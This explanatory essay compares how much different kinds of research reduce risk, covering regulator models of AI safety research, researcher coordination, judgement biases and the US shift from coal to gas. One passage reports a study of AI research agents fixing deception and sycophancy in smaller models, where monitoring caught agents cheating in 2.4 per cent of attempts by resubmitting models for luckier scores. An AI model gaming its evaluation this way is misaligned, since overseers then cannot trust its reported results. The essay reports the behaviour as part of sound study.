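Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who promises that the monthly risk will never exceed about 5 per cent and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the danger from the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling. Learning enough to bring it down to the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months, even with all compute devoted to safety research, and the regulator has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the model assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

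One plan is to spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then develop AI at the original pace. Compute quadruples during that year, so capability research can then keep to the original pace with an eighth of the compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The plan needs only 0.69 of the assumed productivity. At that productivity, an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe remains, and customers lose 13 per cent of the services they would otherwise have received over five years.

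Both models assume that a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Gan obtained this figure by assuming that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. According to the second paper, "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard." The models therefore show what follows if the slope of safety research is steep, but not whether it is. They also show that the best time to do the research depends on whether early knowledge remains useful for later systems.

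### When AI does the research

Gan tests whether to delay a year-long pause for safety research, since that research may become more productive as AI improves. Even if productivity triples over the period, the pause does most good at the start. The best date moves to about month 9 only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as systems advance, and waiting then lowers the risk by only about three points more than pausing at the start.

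Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide some evidence of what AI can already contribute. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model to run research agents that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, such as deception and flattering agreement with users. Five agents worked on each problem at the same time. Each agent read earlier research and proposed a training method. After an automated check of its code, it trained a model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on public tests, and the agents shared their results before trying again.

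For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the humans. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from made no clear difference. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem.

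Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. A full 48-hour run by five agents would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, although the $4 does not cover the hardware used to train the models. The comparison was also uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of those attempts probably scored well by luck. The monitoring system detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score.

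Slopes estimated with human labour may therefore be out of date for problems with good tests. The 2025 survey of 105 research areas, for instance, asked what $10 million would achieve over two years, and in some areas that money can now pay for far more attempts. But a human researcher's own contribution may be worth less. Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years of work on a problem and agents add the equivalent of another 900. With logarithmic returns, one more human year is then worth a tenth of what it was.

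Human work that lets the agents start on a new problem becomes more valuable. The agents needed a test to work towards, and Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too new or too rare to have one. They suggest that humans choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and humans refine the results. A researcher should probably design a reliable test for a failure that nobody can yet measure rather than try another remedy for flattery. The study measured test scores, not the risk of catastrophe, so it leaves open how much AI labour has changed the slopes that matter most.

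### The next person and the whole field

In the first invented example, a year of work removed 0.071 points of risk on problem B but only 0.010 on problem A. Suppose 100 researchers, each with a year to spare, all choose B because of this comparison. Together they remove 1.25 points. By the time the last one joins, another year of work on B removes only 0.002 points, so that person would have removed nearly five times as much on A. The best split is about 49 people on B and 51 on A, which removes 1.47 points.

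The next person should join B, even though slightly more than half of the next hundred should join A. A researcher who knows how the whole field should divide its work therefore still has to consider where other people are going. The researcher should join B if nobody else is moving, but A if more than roughly 35 others are about to join B. When people can't find out what the others will do, each can choose at random, with a 49 per cent chance of picking B, and the group will usually end up close to the best division.

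Other people may also react to what one person does. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) warns that simply comparing the world with and without one's own action stops working well in a community of thousands who adjust to each other. *Doing good together* (Todd, 2018) gives the example of a research institute that is $100,000 short. A donor who fills the gap may achieve less than expected, because other donors would probably have filled it eventually. But the donation isn't wasted, because those donors can now support something else.

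The same applies to jobs. Suppose a researcher takes a post on B that an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled, and that applicant goes to work on A. The field gains a year of work on A, so the total risk falls by 0.010 points instead of 0.071. If the applicant leaves AI safety, the field gains nothing.

A person can still ask what their own choice would change, provided they count other people's responses, so none of this requires a new theory in which the group makes the decisions. The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that some of the best ways of doing good need deliberate coordination, but denies that moral thinking about individuals leaves out something essential about groups.

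### Taking other people's conduct as given

Treating other people's choices as fixed can leave everyone worse off, even if each person calculates correctly. Suppose two funders each have a dollar to spend, and they share one concern but also have a private concern each. A dollar spent on the shared concern is worth 0.7 to each of them, while a dollar spent on a private concern is worth 1 to the funder who gives it and nothing to the other. Each funder gains more by spending on the private concern, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. If they agreed to spend on the shared concern, both would get 1.4.

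AI companies can use similar reasoning to excuse dangerous work, arguing that they add very little risk because their rivals are building the same systems anyway. One participant in an online discussion of this argument imagined three companies, each with an 80 per cent chance of building a system that could kill everyone. The first system built decides the outcome and has a 90 per cent chance of being unsafe. The risk is 89.3 per cent with three companies and 86.4 per cent with two. Each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing alone would lower the risk by only 2.9 percentage points, but if all three withdrew, the risk would fall to zero.

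Critics of the argument compare such a company to a laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, which would be unacceptable even if another laboratory were also careless. They add that a company can make any increase in risk look small by taking smaller steps. They also say that if ten companies each add a percentage point in a month, the total rises by about ten points.

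The critics are right that a small marginal effect doesn't make the total acceptable or settle whether someone may endanger others. A company also can't safely treat its rivals' conduct as fixed, because continuing may encourage them to continue, and offering to stop may make an agreement possible. Some defenders of AI companies argue instead that the company's presence makes a good outcome more likely. That would justify the work if true, but it needs its own evidence. The critics' objection has less force for someone choosing between two safety projects, since neither endangers anyone, but that person should still check whether an agreement with others would achieve more than the best separate choices.

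### How much existing skills should count

In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a critic asked what the scientists who developed solar power should have done instead. Most were presumably experts in semiconductors and silicon, so they would have been little use to companies drilling for gas. Much of their work also came before anyone had good reason to expect new drilling methods to succeed. Wentworth replied that people should probably give almost no weight to the skills they already have. In his view, few people choose their training strategically, and staying in a field because of past training is mostly a sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of letting an unrecoverable expense influence a decision.

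A person's existing skills should count when they choose a problem, because those skills affect what the next year of work will achieve, but the years already spent on training should not. A fair comparison multiplies each problem's slope by the person's productivity on that problem, relative to the average researcher. In the first example, a year on B removes about seven times as much risk as a year on A. Someone who is average at A should therefore choose B unless they would be less than about a seventh as productive as the average researcher on B.

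Retraining also takes time. A person with ten working years left who spends two of them retraining has eight years to use the new skill, so the new work must remove at least 1.25 times as much risk per year as the old work to make up for the lost time. If the work has to be finished in three years, the same retraining leaves one year, and the new work must remove at least three times as much risk per year. Wentworth's advice is therefore good when slopes differ by a factor of a hundred and there is plenty of time. When slopes differ by a factor of two, or a deadline is close, existing skills can determine which work is the better choice.

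A person's skills also matter relative to other people's. Suppose a laboratory needs one person for security and one for policy, and two people are available. The figures show how many thousandths of a point each person would take off the total risk in a year.

| Person | Security | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 1 |

Ana is better than Ben at both jobs, and she is better at security than at policy. But together they achieve 8 if she does policy and he does security, and only 6 the other way round. Ana has a *comparative advantage* in policy, because she gives up only 1 by leaving security while Ben would give up 3. This assumes that both posts need filling and that Ben is willing to take security. If he goes elsewhere, Ana should do security.

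Todd applies the same idea to money. His friend Matt took a well-paid job and gave to charity while Todd worked at 80,000 Hours. Todd believes that if they had both joined 80,000 Hours, the organisation would have struggled to raise money early on and grown more slowly. People who are relatively better at earning can increase what a group achieves by paying for the others' work.

### Spreading bets or finding out first

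Being unsure where extra work would achieve the most isn't in itself a reason to divide one's time. Suppose a year on problem P removes 0.05 points, while a year on Q removes 0.20 if a certain theory is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. If the theory has a 20 per cent chance of being right, a year on Q removes 0.048 points on average. Splitting the year equally between P and Q would remove 0.049 on average, which is less than the 0.05 from a full year on P.

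Spreading work across several projects makes more sense when the budget is large enough that putting it all into one project would reduce the gain from further work there, or when trying several approaches will show which deserves more work later. Individual researchers can still specialise while the field as a whole pursues a range of projects. Cotton-Barratt recommends separate efforts to prepare for AI arriving early and arriving late, partly because preparing for an early arrival may require specific assumptions about what the system will be like, while a late arrival leaves time to recruit people and try more general approaches.

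Studying the problems before choosing one is worthwhile if the result could change the choice and enough work remains to benefit from it. A researcher with ten years who goes straight to P removes 0.5 points. Suppose a year of study would settle whether the theory behind Q is right. The researcher could then spend nine years on the better problem, removing an expected 0.08 points a year, or 0.72 in total. Study would still be worthwhile if it took three and a half years. A researcher with only one year would benefit only if study took less than about four and a half months. If Q could remove at most 0.04 points a year, study would be pointless, because P would be the better choice whatever the result.

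A study takes the same resources however many people use its results, so a field should be willing to support more studies than any one member would. Cotton-Barratt's comparison was a good candidate for further study because replacing one colleague's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion, and few people had tried to improve the estimates.

Which facts are worth learning depends on the decision. Gan's model of who should give up compute tests 13 possibilities for how safety research works and looks for a fixed plan that does well in all of them. If customers can use all the compute that capability research eventually frees, the best fixed plan can leave up to 5.9 points more risk than a plan made with full knowledge. The regulator could close this gap by learning whether safety research also speeds up capability research, because the answer changes which plans are feasible.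 Learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not reduce the gap, since nearly the same plan is best either way.

The same fact is valuable to a regulator who has promised to keep monthly risk below a ceiling, because keeping that promise requires a plan that works even at the lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out. Gan calculates that if the regulator could rule out anything below the assumed level, learning first and then developing AI at the original pace would deprive customers of only 4.1 per cent of five years' services, instead of 13 per cent.

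## How small gains come to be overrated

Choosing between problems B and C is easy for a researcher who knows that a year on B would remove 36 times as much risk. Psychologists have found several habits of judgement that make such differences harder to notice. None of their experiments tested researchers choosing between projects. Most participants were students or members of the public answering questions about refugees, cars or clinics, so the results show which errors to look for but not how common they are in AI safety.

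### A large share of a small problem

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 162 students about sending a water-purification plane to camps of Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 sick people alive wherever it went. It would meet another 45 per cent of the need for clean water in a camp of 11,000 people, and another 2 per cent in a camp of 250,000. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They chose to send the plane to the small camps 93 per cent of the time and to the large ones 59 per cent of the time. These figures leave out the 17 per cent of students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

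In another experiment, 165 students stated the minimum number of lives a medical treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65 per cent of them set a higher minimum for diseases that killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. By that standard, a treatment that saved 10,000 people a year would deserve the money if it treated the first disease but not the second. When the same students compared three treatments side by side and saw how many lives each would save, most ranked them by that number, and only 16 per cent ranked them by the share of deaths prevented.

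Seeing the options together does not always help so much. Bartels (2006), in *Proportion Dominance*, had 44 students compare pairs of programmes, such as one that would save 225 of the 300 people at risk in one city and one that would save 230 of the 920 at risk in another. In 48 per cent of their answers, the students leaned towards the programme that saved a larger share of those at risk but fewer people. Psychologists call this preference *proportion dominance*. Bartels then gave similar choices to 70 other students and afterwards asked them what should matter. Forty-nine rated the difference in the number saved as more important than the difference in the share.

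People can overrate small gains by looking mainly at the fraction of a problem that the work removes and neglecting how large the problem is. Cutting a risk of 20 percentage points by 1 per cent removes 0.2 points, while halving a risk of 0.2 points removes only 0.1, even though halving a risk sounds much more impressive.

Attempts to repeat the refugee experiments have had mixed results. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, collected data from 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They repeated the water-plane experiment twice and found the same preference as the original both times. They also repeated, three times, an earlier experiment in which 54 students compared aid to a large or a small camp with unrelated projects such as road repairs. The students had favoured the small camp, but people in all three repeats favoured the large one. One possible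 reason for the mixed results is that the water-plane scenarios stated what percentage of the need each flight would meet, and people judged by that percentage.

Bartels's students also gave up only 5 lives out of 230, and their preference for the larger share might not hold when the difference is 36-fold. In a further experiment with 54 students, Bartels found that this preference was weaker among those who preferred analysis to intuition.

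The share of a problem that remains is sometimes the one that matters. Bartels mentions Milwaukee, where a parasite in the water supply made many people ill in 1993. The treatment works were removing about 99 per cent of the parasite, and the city allocated $89 million for improvements, including raising this to 99.999 per cent. Bartels presents this as a lot of money for a small absolute improvement. But people presumably fell ill from the 1 per cent that got through, and the improved works would let through only a thousandth as much. The percentages don't show how much illness this prevented or what else $89 million could have bought, and we would need to know both to judge the spending.

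### Gains in the wrong units

American car makers state fuel efficiency in miles per gallon. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University showed in 2008 that this unit misleads people about which cars are worth replacing. They asked 77 students to rank five car replacements by how much fuel each would save someone who drives 10,000 miles a year.

| Change of car (miles per gallon) | Gallons saved | Correct rank | Students' average rank |
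|---|---|---|---|
| 34 to 50 | 94.1 | 3 | 1.18 |
| 18 to 28 | 198.4 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 42 to 48 | 29.8 | 5 | 3.29 |
| 16 to 20 | 125.0 | 2 | 3.73 |
| 22 to 24 | 37.9 | 4 | 4.86 |

Sixty per cent of the students ranked the changes by the increase in miles per gallon, and 1 per cent ranked them correctly. The fuel a car burns is the distance divided by its miles per gallon, so each extra mile per gallon saves less than the one before. Going from 16 to 17 saves about 37 gallons over 10,000 miles, while going from 42 to 43 saves less than 6. Students who ranked by miles per gallon treated these steps as equal, so they misjudged the slope, which is the fuel saved by each extra mile per gallon. Miles per gallon also hides the size of the problem, because a higher number means a car burns less fuel.

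Larrick and Soll then asked 171 adults how a town should upgrade its 200 vehicles. The town could replace 100 vehicles that did 15 miles per gallon with ones that did 19, or 100 that did 34 with ones that did 44. The first plan saves about 14,000 gallons a year and the second about 6,700. Only 25 per cent of the people who saw just miles per gallon chose the first plan, compared with 64 per cent of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles. *The MPG Illusion*, a guide for teachers, describes an online quiz in which most students wrongly think that going from 20 miles per gallon to 50 saves more fuel than going from 10 to 20. The first change saves 3 gallons per 100 miles and the second saves 5. The quiz is a teaching demonstration, not a formal replication.

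People make a related mistake about time. Svenson (2008), in *Decisions among time saving options*, tested how people choose between ways of speeding up a journey or a clinic. Jarrett (2008) gives examples in *We’re useless at choosing between time-saving options*. On a 100-kilometre journey, going from 30 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 80 minutes, and going from 60 to 130 saves 54. Most participants thought the second saved more time. In a clinic with 440 patients a day, raising the number each doctor sees daily from 4 to 8 frees 55 doctors, and raising it from 5 to 11 frees 48. Most participants thought the second change would free more doctors.

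Svenson's explanation is that people compare the ratios of the new speeds to the old ones. The correct formula is

time saved = time taken now × (1 − 1/ratio)

The ratio gives the fraction of time saved, so people who compare only ratios ignore how long the activity takes now. Like proportion dominance, this is an error about size, and the novice programmers in Wentworth's essay could easily make it. They made step 1 ten times as fast, which sounds far better than shortening step 2 by a tenth, but it saved only 0.3 seconds, while shortening step 2 would have saved 9.5.

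Other researchers have found the bias in several settings. *Pace yourself* describes an experiment in which people preferred raising a factory's output from 50 to 120 units an hour over raising it from 30 to 60. For an order of 600 units, the first change saves 7 hours and the second saves 10. Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013), in *The time-saving bias*, cite a field study in which professional taxi drivers overestimated the time they would save by driving faster, but by less than other drivers did, so experience seems to reduce the error without removing it. Training has a similar effect. Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson (2014), in *Modeling and debiasing resource saving judgments*, gave people a task that let them see that going from 40 to 60 items per worker saves less labour than going from 20 to 40. Their later judgements improved but were still biased.

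In 2010 the environmental researcher Shahzeen Attari and her colleagues published a survey of 505 Americans, who misjudged both the size of a problem (the energy that various devices use) and the gain from acting on it (the energy that various actions save). On average, their estimates were too low by a factor of 2.8. They slightly overestimated the figures for low-energy activities and greatly underestimated those for high-energy ones, so the differences between actions looked much smaller than they are. When asked for the most effective way to save energy, most people suggested cutting back, for instance by turning off lights, rather than buying the more efficient equipment that experts recommend.

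### Logarithmic perception

A reader of Wentworth's essay suggested a single cause for such errors: people may perceive quantities on a roughly logarithmic scale, because measurement errors tend to grow in proportion to the quantity measured. On such a scale, the step from 1 to 10 looks as large as the step from 10 to 100.

Research on the senses gives the idea some support. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only when it exceeds a fixed percentage of the original, and Gustav Fechner proposed a logarithmic law of perception based on this. Later work found that a power law fits better. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study in which the perceived scale of a war was proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32. With that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths seems only about twice as large. If people perceived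 savings in run time the same way, 9.5 seconds would seem about three times as much as 0.3 seconds, though it is 32 times as much.

This could explain why people find the loss from a poor choice tolerable, but not why they make the choice, because someone who sees 9.5 seconds as only three times 0.3 seconds still sees that it is more. The compression also depends on how the numbers are presented. When the researchers stated the same casualties as deaths per day instead of per war, the exponent rose to 0.99 and the distortion almost disappeared.

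### Colleagues and test scores

Wentworth gives a social explanation, using the example of a plan to cut carbon emissions by combining many partial measures, such as solar power, wind power and more efficient engines. The plan is attractive partly because it treats everybody's work as necessary. If someone points out that one measure has achieved nearly all of the reduction, the people working on the others, and their friends, take it as an attack on their status. They look for reasons why the work matters, and the standard defences of a small gain are easy to find. Wentworth offers no data on how often this happens, but it would explain why intelligent people defend their own field with arguments they would reject in someone else's.

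People who take offence at having their work called an epsilon may still be right to defend it. Wentworth credited practically all of the fall in emissions from American power generation to natural gas. One critic replied with figures from the US Energy Information Administration. Emissions fell by 28 per cent between 2005 and 2017, and switching between fossil fuels accounted for only about half of the fall. Gas was still the largest single cause, but the other measures together achieved about as much. The people who defended those measures had a better case than Wentworth allowed, and anyone who dismisses work as an epsilon needs to measure it too.

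Some small gains are also overrated because they are easy to measure. The novices could time their program and report a saving of 0.3 seconds the same afternoon. A researcher who raises a model's score on a safety test can publish the result, and a funder can see what the money bought. But nobody can observe a fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe, so work on a problem that has no test may produce no visible results for years.

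Suppose one project will certainly remove 0.01 points of risk, while another has a 20 per cent chance of removing 0.2 points and otherwise removes nothing. The second removes 0.04 points on average, four times as much, but four times out of five its researchers will have no success to report. A funder who rewards visible results will tend to prefer the first. Measurable work has advantages, since researchers can correct their mistakes faster, and the AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested could only work on problems that had a score. An estimate of what the next year of work would achieve should include those advantages, but not the ease of reporting a result.

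### When small gains add up

Small gains are worth collecting when there are many of them, each takes little effort, they do not overlap, and nobody has a better use for the effort. SQLite, the database on which Curtsinger and Berger tested their profiler, is an example. In 2014 its project leader, Richard Hipp, announced that a new version did 50 per cent more work in the same processor time than a version released 16 months earlier. The developers had made hundreds of small changes, some of which improved speed by as little as 0.05 per cent, and Hipp considered a gain of 0.25 per cent a huge win. If every change had improved speed by 0.1 per cent, they would have needed about 400 changes to reach 50 per cent.

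Each change was too small to measure on an ordinary computer, so the developers used a tool that simulates the processor and counts its operations. Without it, they could not have told small improvements from small setbacks. People who hope to reduce AI risk through hundreds of tiny improvements have no such tool, and some of their changes might increase the risk without anyone noticing.

Small gains can also add up to much less than expected if they overlap. Ten safety filters that each stop 5 per cent of attacks will together stop about 40 per cent if they work independently, but only 5 per cent if they all catch the same attacks. The time spent on small changes also adds up. Four hundred changes that take a day each use more than a working year, and their combined gain has to be compared with what one larger project could achieve in that time.

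It can be hard to tell whether anything better is available, even in a well-studied program. The SQLite developers' small changes were worth making, but Curtsinger and Berger measured the program in a different way and found a much larger gain from changing seven lines.

### Parfit on small effects

The philosopher Derek Parfit seems at first to disagree with Wentworth. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argues that it is a mistake to ignore an act's effects because they are small, or even imperceptible. In one of his examples, a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and a thousand other people each have a pint of water to give. They pour the water into a cart that takes it to the men, who share it equally. One person's pint gives each man only an extra thousandth of a pint, which he would never notice. But it adds a full pint to what the men drink in total, and if everyone kept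 their water because their own contribution was imperceptible, the men would get nothing.

Parfit objects to people who count a small effect as zero, while Wentworth objects to people who count it correctly but don't compare it with the alternatives. The two points are compatible, because comparing a small gain with an alternative requires first giving the gain its full value. Parfit's example also shows that an effect can be tiny for each person and substantial in total, so the comparison has to use the total. The donors in the example have no better use for their water. If one of them could take a pint to a man who would otherwise die and whom nobody else could reach, Parfit's argument would give no reason to pour it into the cart.

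Another of Parfit's examples depends on opportunity cost. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. Dividing the hundred lives by four would credit you with saving 25 people by staying, which is more than the ten you could save elsewhere. Parfit rejects this way of counting because 100 people survive if you stay and 110 if you go.

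### Checking a small gain

Someone defending a small gain can start by stating the most it could achieve, in the same units as the total. One reader of Wentworth's essay did this for campaigns that urge households to recycle and save energy. By that reader's figures, even if the campaigns eliminated all household emissions, American emissions would fall by only about 12 per cent. Using the same units as the total also guards against the miles-per-gallon error. For example, a safety team that has made a step ten times as reliable should work out how many accidents that prevents.

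The next step is to name the best alternative use of the same effort and compare both gains in the same units. The alternative must be something the same person could do, such as spending a few days finding out which problem matters more. In some of the experiments, people judged better when they saw the totals together, although Bartels's students often favoured the larger share even then. If someone searches honestly and finds no better alternative, the small gain is worth having.

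Finally, it helps to ask how much of the problem would remain if the work succeeded completely. For the novices, nearly all of the run time would remain. Anyone who argues that small gains will add up should be able to say roughly how many more are needed, where they will come from and who will do the work. The SQLite developers could have answered these questions, because they had a long supply of small changes and a tool that measured each one.

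## How the largest problem comes to be overrated

Unlike most people who defend a small gain, people who choose a problem for its size have compared their options, but by the wrong quantity. They know which problem contributes most to the total, or which approach has achieved most so far, and they assume that the next unit of work would also do the most good there.

Wentworth's example of the fall in carbon emissions from American electricity is a good test of that assumption. In 2018 he credited practically all of the fall to the switch from coal to gas, and wrote that everything else, including decades of research on solar cells by thousands of academics, had contributed barely anything. He acknowledged that solar power might one day become a major source of energy and that he didn't know whether work on it would pay off. But he predicted that one approach would be far more effective than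 all the others combined.

### Seven wedges

Wentworth was criticising a plan by two Princeton professors, the ecologist Stephen Pacala and the engineer Robert Socolow. In *Stabilization Wedges* (2004), they asked whether existing technology could stop carbon emissions from growing for 50 years. Annual emissions were then 7 billion tonnes of carbon and on course to reach 14 billion by 2054. On a graph, the gap between the rising line and a flat one is a triangle, which they cut into seven equal wedges. Each wedge represents an activity whose emissions savings grow steadily from zero to a billion tonnes a year.

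Pacala and Socolow listed 15 ways of filling a wedge, all already in use on an industrial scale. The world could double the fuel economy of two billion cars, for instance. It could replace 1,400 gigawatts of coal power with gas, which would take four times as much gas power as existed at the time. Or it could install 2,000 gigawatts of solar panels, 700 times the capacity of 2004. They doubted that any one option could fill even half of the triangle.

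The plan doesn't rank the options. Pacala and Socolow left out costs because they wanted to show that the technology was ready, not to advise anyone on where to spend the next dollar. They did claim that no option could do half the job, but that claim is about the most each option could contribute worldwide over 50 years, so a decade of figures from American power stations could not refute it.

### Dividing the credit

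The critic who credited gas with only about half of the 28 per cent fall between 2005 and 2017 used figures from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The agency's analysts calculated what generating 2017's electricity would have emitted with the fuel mix of 2005, and found that the change in the mix had saved 674 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year. They attributed 348 million tonnes, or 52 per cent, to the shift from coal to gas and 325 million to the growth of carbon-free sources. Gas accounts for a larger share, 61 per cent, of the total savings since 2005.

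Even the 52 per cent depends on a choice of method. The EIA assumes in effect that each extra unit of carbon-free electricity replaced the average fossil-fuel mix of 2005, which was mostly coal. If it replaced the cleaner mix of 2017 instead, gas accounts for about 60 per cent of the saving in the same data. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right, because the two changes overlap and coal power replaced by one can't also be replaced by the other.

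Both calculations also leave out demand, which had almost stopped growing. According to EIA's *Carbon dioxide emissions from the U.S. power sector have declined 28%* (2018), emissions in 2017 would have been 654 million tonnes higher if demand had kept rising by 1.9 per cent a year, as it did from 1996 to 2005. Counting this as a saving would reduce gas's share of the total saving to about a quarter. The critic did not press the point, because the result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate.

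Wentworth conceded that gas was not far ahead of everything else combined, but pointed out that it was still ahead. He then returned to opportunity cost, asking whether emissions would be lower if the subsidies and campaigns for solar and wind power had gone to gas instead. He thought people could have made this choice ten years earlier without special foresight, because the switch to gas had already begun.

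The critic replied that the essay's argument depended on the stronger claim, because work on the other approaches is a waste of time only if one approach dominates them overwhelmingly, and a cause that accounts for half of the effect does not. The critic also doubted that subsidies would have done as much for gas. Gas had presumably spread because it was cheap, whereas governments subsidised solar and wind power partly to pay for the work that would make them cheap.

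The EIA supports the critic here, describing the switch to gas as largely market driven and the growth of renewable power as driven largely by state policies and federal tax incentives. This weakens the case for putting more effort into gas, even if gas deserves most of the credit. Power companies were already replacing coal because gas saved them money, so a campaigner who joined in might have changed very little. A cause's share of a past result doesn't determine the slope, which depends on what would have happened with a little more effort.

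### The record since 2017

Later official figures support Wentworth's view more strongly. EIA's *Electric power sector CO2 emissions drop as generation mix shifts from coal* (2021) attributes 65 per cent of the fall between 2005 and 2019 to the switch from coal to gas and 30 per cent to renewable power. These figures come from a different dataset, so the rise from 52 to 65 per cent does not mean that gas's share of the reduction grew after 2017.

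By 2024, emissions from the US power sector were 41 per cent below their 2005 level. *U.S. Emissions*, a summary by the American climate policy organisation C2ES, attributes the fall to the shift to gas, the growth of renewables and demand levelling off.

In 2025 the switch to gas went into reverse. EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026) gives these preliminary figures for the power sector:

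| Source | Change in generation, 2024 to 2025 (terawatt-hours) | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | +85 | +13% |
| Natural gas | −64 | −4% |
| Solar | +75 | +34% |
| Wind | +12 | +3% |

Emissions rose by 58 million tonnes, or 4 per cent, because demand grew and coal supplied more of it. Without the extra 75 terawatt-hours of solar power, they would have risen by about another 27 million tonnes if gas plants had generated that electricity, or about 69 million if coal plants had. Solar power now supplies roughly 7 per cent of the sector's electricity, not counting panels on roofs.

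The reversal shows that the gains from gas can be lost, because a company with both gas and coal plants can switch back to coal whenever gas becomes expensive. Solar panels don't carry this risk, since they need no fuel. In 2021 the EIA had already forecast that higher gas prices would push power companies back towards coal for a time. Still, one year doesn't establish a trend, and a hot summer accounted for part of the rise in demand.

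World solar capacity has grown faster than Pacala and Socolow had reason to expect. They started from a capacity of 3 gigawatts, growing at 30 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have taken about 25 years to reach the 2,000 gigawatts needed for a wedge. According to the industry association SolarPower Europe, the world passed that figure in 2024, after 20 years. These panels do not quite fill the wedge, because a wedge requires them to replace coal and many have met new demand instead. The energy research group Ember calculated that solar panels produced 8.8 per cent of the world's electricity in the first half of 2025, up from 6.9 per cent a year earlier.

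Wentworth was therefore right that gas was the largest single cause of the change in the American fuel mix, but wrong that it was practically the only one, since gas accounts for between half and two thirds of the saving by any of these methods. His remark that solar cells had barely affected emissions was a poor guide to the effect they would soon have, but it was roughly true of the United States in 2018. Wind and solar together supplied only about 8 per cent of the country's electricity in 2017, and most of that was wind.

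His prediction that one approach will beat all the others combined can't be judged yet. If it comes true, the winner could well be solar power, and anyone who had picked a winner from the 2018 results would have been wrong. We also can't tell whether emissions would be lower today if the effort spent on solar cells had gone into gas. That depends on how much faster power companies would have switched to gas and what solar researchers could have contributed to drilling.

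### Learning by doing

Solar power changed places in the ranking largely because its cost fell as the industry grew. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Workers and managers find better methods as they go, and suppliers build larger factories. Economists call this *learning by doing*. If every doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, then

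cost of the next unit = initial cost × (total output ÷ initial output)^(−0.322)

The exponent is the logarithm of 0.8 to base 2. Going from 3 gigawatts of solar panels to 2,000 takes 9.4 doublings, which would cut the cost by 88 per cent. The actual fall was steeper. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by around 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024 alone, to about 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

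With learning by doing, the gain from additional work can rise as people do more of it, the opposite of diminishing returns. Suppose a country emits 100 units of carbon. Switching to gas removes one unit for every $10 million, up to 50 units. Solar power has removed only a tenth of a unit so far and costs $40 million per unit, but its cost falls by 20 per cent each time the total it has removed doubles. The table compares spending a whole budget on gas with spending it all on solar.

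| Budget ($ million) | Units removed by gas | Units removed by solar |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 230 | 23 | 23 |
| 500 | 50 | 71 |
| 630 | 50 | 99 |

At first, a dollar spent on gas removes four times as much carbon as a dollar spent on solar power. Solar power becomes as cheap as gas only after about 7.4 units, and reaching that point costs $30 million more than removing the same amount with gas. A country that always bought the cheapest reduction available would never spend that extra $30 million. It would spend $500 million on gas, remove half of its emissions and then have to start on solar power at the original price. As with a risk that has a threshold, the country can find the better plan only by comparing whole programmes.

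This is an argument against judging by either the present slope or past results, but it only works if costs fall, and some don't. The energy researcher Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that French nuclear reactors became more expensive to build as the country gained experience with them. An advocate who promises that a weak approach will improve with practice should be able to show some evidence, such as a cost that has already fallen over several doublings. Solar panels had such a record long before they mattered to the climate.

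The country in the example might also do better to wait. If other countries pay for the early panels, it can spend its money on gas and buy solar power once the price has fallen. Germany and Japan paid for many of the expensive early panels, and Chinese manufacturers later made panels cheaply, which benefited buyers everywhere. But if every country had waited, the price would have stayed high.

### An early leader with a low ceiling

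The other reason not to judge gas by its early results is that switching from coal to gas can remove only part of the emissions from electricity. According to the EIA, American coal plants emitted 2,257 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 2019, and gas plants emitted 976. In 2005 coal supplied half of the country's electricity and gas about a fifth. At those rates, replacing every coal plant with gas would have cut emissions from electricity by about half, and more work on the switch would then have achieved nothing.

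By 2019 coal's share had fallen to 23 per cent. Replacing the rest would have removed about a third of the remaining emissions, so the switch had already achieved more than half of what it could. These figures count only carbon dioxide. Gas wells and pipelines also leak methane, which warms the climate, so the greatest possible benefit of the switch is somewhat smaller.

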